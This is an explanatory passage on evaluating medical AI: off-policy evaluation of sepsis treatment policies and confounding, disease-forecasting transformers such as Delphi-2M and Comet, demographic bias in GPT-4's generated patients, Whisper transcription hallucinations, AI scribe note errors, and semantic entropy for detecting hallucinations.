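| HalfCheetah | 241.7 | 204.0 | 217.8 | 219.1 |
| HumanoidStandup | 14,170 | 8,417 | 9,372 | 9,221 |

For Swimmer, the uncorrected estimate was nearly three times the true return. Weighting removed 83% of the error but overshot. For HumanoidStandup, which has the most complex state of the three, weighting removed only 17% of the error and raised the standard error from 28 to 375. Accuracy generally improved as the researchers weighted more steps, up to around 80 to 100. They suggest combining the weights with methods that reduce variance.

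The robots were much easier to evaluate than patients would be, because the policy that collected the data chose its actions from the same measurements that the model received. Doctors also act on things that are never recorded.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known sepsis policy is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. A 2019 follow-up by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, describes it as a demonstration that reinforcement learning can make useful treatment recommendations from intensive-care data. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected reward.

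The training data came from 17,083 adults with sepsis in MIMIC-III, the Boston database, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. The developers split each patient's record into four-hour blocks. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a clustering algorithm then defined 750 patient states, and an algorithm called policy iteration looked for which of 25 treatment options would reduce mortality most in each state. Policy iteration calculates the expected outcome of each option under the current policy, switches every state to its best option, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

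750 states and 25 options make 18,750 combinations. If each patient contributed 12 blocks and these were spread evenly, each combination would have about 11 blocks. Suppose that all 25 options in some state carry the same 20% risk of death. The chance that all 11 patients given a particular option survive is 8.6%, and the chance that this happens for at least one of the 25 options is 89%. A program that chose the option with the lowest observed mortality would then choose one that looked safer only by chance. Testing the policy on other patients can reveal that it overestimated survival.

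The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given, and survival was best among patients whose actual doses were closest to its recommendations, according to a summary of the 2018 results in *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found the same pattern with its own policy and took it as a sign that following the policy could improve survival.

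Other researchers questioned whether hospital records can support such conclusions. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), which proposes a way for clinicians to help design these studies, cites a critique in which Jeter and colleagues question whether the AI Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies. It also cites Gottesman and colleagues on evaluating reinforcement learning with observational health data.

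Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, write that learned sepsis policies still face a "severe evaluation challenge", which includes the choice of reward. Survival is known only at the end, so it gives little guidance on any single dose. Their reward therefore adds factors that contribute to death and indicators from the treatment guidelines, so the quality of the learned policy depends partly on whether those guidelines are right.

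### Reasons that are missing from the records

Patients who received the recommended doses may have survived more often because they were less ill to begin with. This is confounding, where the same factor affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

Suppose that a group of patients have identical records, but half of them look much worse at the bedside, with mottled skin and confusion that nobody writes down. Their risk of death is 40%, and that of the others is 10%. Doctors give a high dose to 80% of the patients who look worse and to 20% of the others. Suppose also that the dose makes no difference. Mortality is then

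- with a high dose, 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%
- with a low dose, 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%

A model trained on these records would predict 16% mortality if everyone received the low dose, but actual mortality would be 25%. The low-dose policy would also pass the test that the sepsis studies used, because patients whose treatment matched it died less than half as often as the rest.

Let u stand for the unrecorded appearance. In the records, the risk of death for state s and dose a is

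Σ_u P(death|s, a, u) P(u|s, a),

but a policy that gives dose a to everyone in state s would produce a risk of

Σ_u P(death|s, a, u) P(u|s).

The two differ because doctors choose the dose partly based on u, so the distribution of u differs between patients who received different doses. Importance weights correct the model towards the distribution of the records, but in this example it already matches them perfectly, so every weight is 1 and the 9-point error remains. The method without a model fails for the same reason. It compares the new policy with the doctors' average behaviour in state s, which hides the difference in how they treated the two halves of the group.

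Even weak confounding matters. If doctors gave the high dose to 60% of the patients who looked worse and to 40% of the others, mortality would be 28% with the high dose and 22% with the low one. Conversely, a drug can also appear to save lives because doctors withhold it from patients they consider beyond help.

Recording more of what doctors see would reduce this bias, but researchers cannot tell from the records whether anything important is still missing. A randomized trial avoids the problem because random assignment makes u equally common in both groups on average. However, the trial would need about 4,200 patients in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 25% to 22%. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, also calls for attention to causal factors and for prospective evaluation before anyone deploys these policies.

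*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to study how the AI Clinician's advice affects doctors' prescribing. If the advice changes a prescription, this shows that doctors are willing to follow it, but not whether a patient would benefit.

### Sampling a patient's future illnesses

Forecasting a patient's health under usual care does not require separating the effect of a treatment from the reasons for giving it. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a version of the language model GPT-2 modified to predict a person's next diagnosis and when it will occur, instead of the next piece of text. It covers 1,256 diagnoses and death, and also uses sex, body mass index, smoking and alcohol consumption.

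For each possible event i, the model outputs a rate λᵢ. If Λ is the sum of all the rates, the waiting time until the next event has an exponential distribution with mean 1/Λ, and the event is i with probability λᵢ/Λ. Suppose that only three events are possible, with yearly rates of 0.03 for pneumonia, 0.01 for diabetes and 0.01 for death. The next event then occurs after 20 years on average and has a 60% chance of being pneumonia. To simulate one possible future, the program draws an event and a time, adds them to the person's history, recalculates the rates and repeats.

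A generative model can estimate a patient's risk by simulating many possible futures and counting how many include the event. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026), a model simulates 100 futures for a patient. If 60 of them include a return to hospital within 30 days, the estimated risk is 60%. ("Zero-shot" means that the model was not trained for that particular task.) The article stresses that because these frequencies come from a simulator, they may not match real probabilities.

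Sampling a limited number of simulated futures adds a further error. With 100 futures and a risk of 60%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. Estimating the risk of a rare disease takes many more futures. If a patient's risk is 1%, there is a 55% chance that none of 60 futures will contain the disease, and the smallest estimate above zero is 1.7%.

*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method with models trained on Cosmos, a database run by the medical software company Epic. The researchers, most of whom work for Epic, selected the records of 118 million patients and set aside 10% for testing. Their models, called Comet, generate a sequence of diagnoses, laboratory results, prescriptions, procedures and visits. Across 78 tasks, the largest model generally matched or outperformed programs trained for each task separately.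 For example, its AUROC for predicting a return to hospital within 30 days was 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best specialized program.

The largest Comet model did less well at predicting the first occurrence of six diseases, each of which affected fewer than 1.5% of patients within two years. With 60 simulated futures per patient, it had a higher AUROC than the specialized programs on only one of the six, but a better precision–recall score on all six. Waxler and colleagues suspect that these tasks need more futures, because performance on them was especially sensitive to how many were used.

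### Accurate for a population, uncertain for a person

Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank and validated it on another 100,639. Within five-year age bands, predicted disease rates closely matched observed rates. The average AUROC was about 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. Delphi-2M was about as good as established risk scores for cardiovascular disease and dementia, but for diabetes it was worse than a single blood test, HbA1c.

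They also simulated one future from age 60 for each of about 63,600 participants. At ages 70 to 75, the simulated disease rates agreed well with the real ones. But only 17% of the diagnoses simulated for individuals were correct in the first year, and fewer than 14% after 20 years. Predictions based on age and sex alone were correct 12% to 13% of the time. Much of the remaining uncertainty is probably aleatoric, because two people with the same history can have very different futures. A health service could therefore use the simulations to plan hospital capacity, but a single simulation is not a reliable prediction for a patient.

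To validate the model externally, the team applied it unchanged to 1.93 million people in Denmark. The average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank, even though the Danish records contained no information on weight, smoking or alcohol. This is good evidence that the patterns of disease carry over between countries. But the AUROC does not measure calibration, so the predicted risks could still be too high or too low for Danish patients.

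Waxler and colleagues tested calibration by generating 25 one-year futures for each of 20,000 patients and counting the visits to doctors and hospitals. The largest model's predicted probabilities agreed well with the observed frequencies. All the test patients came from Cosmos and from the same years as the training data, so the test does not cover other hospitals or later changes in care. They also did not examine calibration within subgroups. A model that predicts a 10% risk for two equally large groups can be well calibrated overall even if the groups' real risks are 5% and 15%.

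### Who enters the records, and what gets recorded

The two databases have different selection biases. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier, wealthier, better educated and more often white than the British population. Most joined between the ages of 40 and 70, so the data include no deaths before recruitment and too few cases of diseases that kill people young. UK Biobank also has little data on people over 80, and Shmatko and colleagues do not consider the model reliable at those ages. Cosmos contains people who use health services. For Comet, Waxler and colleagues kept only adults with at least two face-to-face visits within two years, which would exclude many healthy people who rarely see a doctor.

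Delphi-2M also learned patterns created by how UK Biobank collected its data. Some participants' hospital or family doctors' records were missing for part of the time. For diseases recorded only in hospitals, the model predicted rates about ten times higher, on average, in people who already had another hospital record. For septicaemia, a bloodstream infection, the predicted rate was eight times higher. Part of this difference is real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be more seriously ill. But if two people were equally ill and only one had hospital records in the database, the model would still give them very different risks.

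The largest Comet model often gave patients a risk of at least 10% for the correct liver, pancreas or bile duct disease weeks before the diagnosis. Waxler and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the model recognized the disease early or responded to tests that doctors had ordered because they already suspected it. In the second case, the doctor would learn nothing new from the warning.

The successor to Comet adds children and recorded deaths. In *Curiosity-0826-4B*, Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026) report AUROCs of 0.916 to 0.942 for death within 7 to 30 days of hospital admission, and 0.821 to 0.848 for death within 3 to 30 days of entering a hospice. They also plotted predicted against observed mortality, but caution that these retrospective results do not show that the estimates are calibrated risks for individuals.

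One reason is that Cosmos can miss deaths outside a hospital, such as at home. If 10% of a group die within a year but the records show only four fifths of these deaths, a model that predicts 8% would appear perfectly calibrated against the records. It would still underestimate the real risk by a fifth.

Incomplete simulations can cause the opposite error, a risk estimate that is too high. The Curiosity model generates a limited number of events per future. A future counts towards the risk estimate if it contains a death or reaches the end of the forecast period. If it does neither after several retries, the program discards it. Suppose that 12 of 60 futures contain a death and the other 48 would end in survival, but 18 of those are discarded because the patient has so many appointments and tests that they reach the event limit first. The program then reports 12/42, or 29%, instead of 20%.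 Nagarathnam and colleagues acknowledge that discarding futures mainly affects long forecasts and patients with many recorded events, who are often the sickest.

Accuracy also varied with age. The AUROC for predicting a sickle cell crisis, a painful complication of an inherited blood disease, was 0.915 in adults but 0.820 to 0.847 in children. For predicting a return to hospital within 30 days, it was 0.718 in newborns, 0.799 in adults and highest in children aged two to five, at 0.854. The researchers warn that results broken down by age may still hide differences between other groups of patients.

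### From a forecast to a treatment

Adding a prescription to a patient's history can change the futures a model generates even if the treatment has no effect. In the sepsis example, a perfect model of the records would forecast 25% mortality before the doctor chose a dose. Adding the high dose to the history would raise the forecast to 34%, although the dose has no effect, because the prescription is evidence that the patient looked ill. The higher forecast is correct, but a doctor who took the increase as the effect of the dose would withhold the dose for no reason.

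The same caution applies to the Curiosity model's forecasts of laboratory results. The model predicts cholesterol and HbA1c 60 to 120 days after a change in medication, with errors 18% to 46% smaller than its predecessor's, but this does not show which medication the patient should take. Nagarathnam and colleagues state that predicting what follows a recorded change in treatment differs from estimating the effect of making that change. Shmatko and colleagues likewise warn against reading Delphi-2M's associations as causes, and Waxler and colleagues leave to future work questions such as what would happen if a patient started metformin, a diabetes drug.

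A correct forecast can lead to a bad decision if the decision changes the care on which the forecast depends. Suppose doctors always admit patients with pneumonia and heart failure to intensive care, where 5% of them die, and 15% would die on an ordinary ward. A model trained on the records correctly forecasts a 5% risk. If the hospital then classifies these patients as low-risk and sends them to the ordinary ward, their mortality rises to 15%.

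Successful use can also make a forecast look wrong. If a model gives a group of patients a 30% risk of returning to hospital, and extra visits from nurses reduce that risk to 20%, the forecast will appear too high. A hospital can avoid this by first running the model without showing the forecasts to staff and comparing them with what happens under usual care. This tests calibration on the hospital's own patients, including small groups if the test runs long enough. The hospital would then need to compare patients whose doctors see the forecasts with patients whose doctors do not, preferably in a randomized trial, to find out whether acting on the forecasts helps anyone.

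## Generated clinical text

Delphi-2M, the model that forecasts diagnoses, is a modified version of an early language model. The language models behind today's chatbots are autoregressive, meaning they generate text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, based on the text so far. In speech recognition models such as OpenAI's Whisper, each token also depends on a recording. AI scribes combine speech recognition with text generation. They record a consultation, transcribe it and draft a note for the patient's file.

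The target distribution depends on the task. For fictional teaching cases, it is the distribution of real patients with the disease. For a transcript, it is close to a single text, the words on the recording. A clinical note can take many forms, so the target distribution covers every note that reports the consultation correctly and omits nothing important.

### Textbook patients

In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to describe patients with each of 18 diseases. For each disease, they ran ten differently worded prompts 100 times each and compared the patients' race and gender in the 1,000 descriptions with published US figures.

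Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in women and in people of African ancestry. Of the 1,000 sarcoidosis patients GPT-4 described, 966 were Black and 835 were female. Among GPT-4's descriptions that stated a gender, 97% of patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 96% of those with multiple sclerosis were women. GPT-4 described men much more often than women for Covid-19 and colon cancer, which are about equally common in both genders. Asian and Hispanic patients were generally underrepresented, except among those with hepatitis B or tuberculosis, where they were overrepresented.

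Each generated patient description can be plausible even though the set is biased. Suppose that 75% of patients with multiple sclerosis are women. A program that always picks the more likely sex would then produce 1,000 believable cases, all of them women. A lecturer who asks for five cases and gets five women has little reason to be suspicious, because five random patients would all be women 24% of the time.

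A sampling setting called temperature can exaggerate the majority. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Zack and colleagues used the default of 0.7. If GPT-4 had learned the correct share of 75% women, the odds of 3 to 1 would become 3^(1/0.7), or 4.8 to 1, and 83% of the generated patients would be women. But temperatures from 0 to 1 gave similar results, and at 1 the program uses the learned probabilities unchanged. Most of the exaggeration must therefore come from the learned distribution.

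Part of the sex bias probably comes from the training text. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) argues that language models learn patterns in writing rather than rates of disease, and that textbooks and teaching cases disproportionately present mood and anxiety disorders as female. Other models trained on similar text could share this dataset bias. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) reports that OLMo, an open model, also generated too many women with sarcoidosis and multiple sclerosis.

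Adding instructions to the prompt did not solve the problem. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider how common each disease is in different groups, the demographic shares hardly changed. When they told it to avoid bias, it generated too many women and Black patients for every disease. Correcting the shares with importance weights would be inefficient. If half of real sarcoidosis patients were Black, the 34 descriptions of patients who were not Black would have to count as 500, and the weighted set would be about as informative as 131 unweighted descriptions. Drawing each patient's age, gender and race from published figures and putting them in the prompt would be simpler and would correct the shares, but the descriptions could still contain stereotypes about each group.

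*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with two reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before the answer. The table shows the number of diseases, out of 18, for which a group's share was wrong by more than 20 percentage points, and the median excess of Black patients.

| Model | Race wrong | Gender wrong | Excess of Black patients |
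|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 12 | 12 | 15 points |
| o3-mini | 14 | 10 | 44 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 12 | 31 points |

The researchers also read the intermediate text for 20 of DeepSeek-R1's descriptions. They found statements that diseases were more prevalent in certain groups, but no figures, which fits their suggestion that the models generate a typical patient instead of a random one. They took the GPT-4 figures from the original study instead of rerunning the model. Both reasoning models date from early 2025, so the results may not apply to their successors.

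*Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 15 cardiovascular conditions. GPT-4 generated too many men for 14 of the conditions, by 30 percentage points on average. For example, 90% of the heart failure patients it generated were men, compared with about half of real patients. GPT-4o did somewhat better, generating too many men for 11 conditions, by 19 points on average, and too many women for the other four.

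Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025), in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, asked two OpenAI models to generate 250 simulated British patients each, without specifying their demographics. Both cohorts differed from the 2021 census in age, sex and ethnicity, and lacked very young and older people. People who need medical care are older on average than the population, which makes the census a questionable target and the lack of older patients an even larger error.

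### The same symptoms in a different patient

Exaggerating a group's share of patients could also distort diagnosis. If a population has equal numbers of men and women, and 60% of the people with a disease are women, a woman is 1.5 times as likely as a man to have it. A program that used a share of 95% would calculate the ratio as 19.

Zack and colleagues tested GPT-4's diagnoses on 19 teaching cases, changing only the patient's race and gender, which should not have mattered in these cases. The rank that GPT-4 gave the correct diagnosis changed significantly in seven cases. In one case, a sexually active teenager had a sore throat caused by infectious mononucleosis. GPT-4 ranked this diagnosis first every time for White patients, but 84% of the time for Black men and 64% for Hispanic and Asian men. In the other runs it put gonorrhoea of the throat first.

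In a case of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), GPT-4 ranked panic and anxiety about one place higher for women than for men. This would probably have done little harm, since pulmonary embolism stayed at the top of the list of diagnoses. The differences in recommended tests are more worrying. Across the 19 cases, GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging 9% less often for Black patients than for White ones. In a heart case, it rated a stress test as highly important in 71% of runs for a man and 58% for a woman. No group did worse in every case, so an average over cases can hide these differences.

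*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarizes later audits. In one by Purkayastha and colleagues, adding a patient's demographics to medical exam questions changed 20.3% of answers across six models. Some of these changes may be random, because a model can give different answers to the same question. FairMedQA, a set of 4,806 matched question pairs, partly avoids this problem by measuring accuracy. Tests of twelve models on it showed accuracy gaps of 3 to 19 percentage points between groups.

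### Words that nobody spoke

A single hallucination in a transcript can do harm. For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper, once in April 2023 and again in May. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They looked for recordings where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than the person had spoken, then checked these by hand.

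Researchers found hallucinations in 1.4% of the recordings they transcribed with Whisper. In one, a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed several people. The researchers judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts harmful because they contained violence, false associations such as invented names or illnesses, or false authority such as links to websites.

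The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. One likely reason is silence. On average, 41% of each recording from the aphasia group contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% in the control group. A pause contains little information about which words to write, so unless the model has learned to write nothing, it may produce text that was common in its training data, much as a reconstruction model fills gaps in a scan with other people's anatomy.

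Silence explains only part of the difference. In the study's regression, raising the silent share from 15% to 41% increases the odds of a hallucination by about 28%. Speakers with aphasia also said about four fewer words per recording, which lowers the odds by about 20%. With these and other differences held constant, aphasia was associated with 44% higher odds, but this estimate was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

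In December 2023, Whisper still hallucinated on 12 of the 187 recordings where Koenecke and colleagues had earlier found hallucinations, nine of them from people with aphasia. Five other companies' programs produced no comparable hallucinations on the same recordings, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The test favoured the other programs, because the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper had failed. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four other speech models wrote text for 25% to 36% of recordings that contained only noise.

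Whisper itself still invents text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Barański and colleagues in which Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.9% for the same model on a different test set. They reduced the rate to 27.3% by adjusting the model's activations, but this made transcription of real speech slightly worse. These rates are much higher than 1.4% because the recordings contained no speech.

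The word error rate, the usual measure of transcription quality, is the number of substituted, inserted and deleted words divided by the number of words spoken. It can hide hallucinations, because a false sentence of 12 words in a consultation of 2,000 words adds only 0.6 percentage points. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends reporting hallucinations separately. The word error rate does reveal disparities between groups of speakers. In the paper's test of six services, with transcripts from October 2023, it was 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia.

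### Errors in drafted notes

AI scribes can make errors in both the transcript and the summary. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch cardiology clinic where a scribe transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as "plantenzorg" (plant care). Another draft included advice to continue chemotherapy, although the patient had only described a history of cancer.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024. Thirty-one doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They reported omissions in 18% of these, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real but misplaced or misattributed information in 9.3%. In 5.3%, they found an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected, such as a false statement that the patient had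 diabetes.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial AI scribes on the same 142 consultations, most of them recorded with actors or taken from existing research collections. Language models searched the 565 resulting notes for errors, and further model runs tried to refute each reported error. In 31.3% of notes, at least one reported error was not refuted. Two of the scribes invented physical examinations for telephone consultations. The lead author works for a company that evaluates AI systems, but the prompts and results are published so that others can repeat the study.

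The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. The same reviewing model confirmed 9.3% of a sample of suspected errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of sampled notes had an error. Two clinicians upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors they checked, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected ones they checked to be genuine, so the strict count misses real errors.

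Error rates also depend on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. Fox and colleagues cite an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues in which 50 doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences. If hallucinations occurred independently at the 1.47% rate, 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one. In a scribe company's comparison, reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes, but also in 20% of notes written by physicians.

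It is less clear how many errors doctors catch before signing. Of the 960 drafts at Davis with editing data, doctors left 14.9% unedited. If serious errors were as common in unedited drafts as in the rated ones, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have entered the records with an uncorrected serious error. The number could be lower, because doctors may have left the best drafts alone, or higher, because edited notes can still contain errors. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians who checked random notes of their own reported that errors were infrequent, but they could report only the errors they noticed.

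Omissions are probably the hardest errors to notice. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found them in all six products it compared. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) suggests that reviewers are less likely to spot missing information than visible mistakes. A doctor can recognize a false diagnosis on reading it, but has to remember an allergy to notice that it is missing. A hospital could measure this by planting visible mistakes and omissions in drafts and counting how many of each doctors correct.

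### Semantic entropy

Some hallucinations change when the model generates the answer again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this to detect them. They sample ten answers to the same question and group them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model checks. If P(c) is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

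SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

(They also describe a version that weights the answers by the probabilities the model gave them.) For example, the cancer drug sotorasib targets a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. Suppose that five of ten answers name this protein, three name a different mutant, G12D, and two name an unrelated protein. The semantic entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats.

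The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and ln 10, or about 2.30, if each had a different meaning. The program groups answers by meaning because, if it compared only their wording, ten correct answers phrased differently would also score 2.30.

If the model had learned the wrong target from its training text, all ten answers might name G12D. The semantic entropy would then be 0, as it would be for ten correct answers, because the formula uses only the share of each answer, not whether it is true. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. As with an ensemble of models, agreement among the answers does not show that bias is low.

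The search for hallucinations in Whisper's transcripts had the same weakness. Koenecke and colleagues compared two runs, so they missed any hallucination that was the same in both, and they say their count is probably an underestimate. For the sarcoidosis descriptions, low entropy is itself a sign of the bias. Because 96.6% of the patients described are Black, the entropy of the split between Black and other patients is 0.15 nats. If half of real patients were Black, it should be 0.69 nats.

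Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, including one biomedical question set. Entropy based on wording alone reached 0.691. The models date from 2023. The researchers withheld the passages containing the answers to make errors more common, whereas an AI scribe has the transcript of the consultation.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* suggests using semantic entropy as a safety gate in clinical work. With an AUROC of 0.79, the gate would be hard to operate because it would raise many false alarms. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow Gaussians with equal spread, a threshold that catches 80% of wrong answers also flags 38% of right ones. At these rates, in a set of 1,000 note sentences with 15 hallucinations, the gate would catch 12 hallucinations and raise about 377 false alarms.

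Checking each statement against the patient's record can also detect errors that the model repeats. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Chung and colleagues in which an AI checker with access to the record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements in summaries of hospital stays. Neither this check nor semantic entropy finds omissions if it examines only the statements in the note. To find a missing allergy, a checker has to check whether each important fact from the consultation appears in the note.
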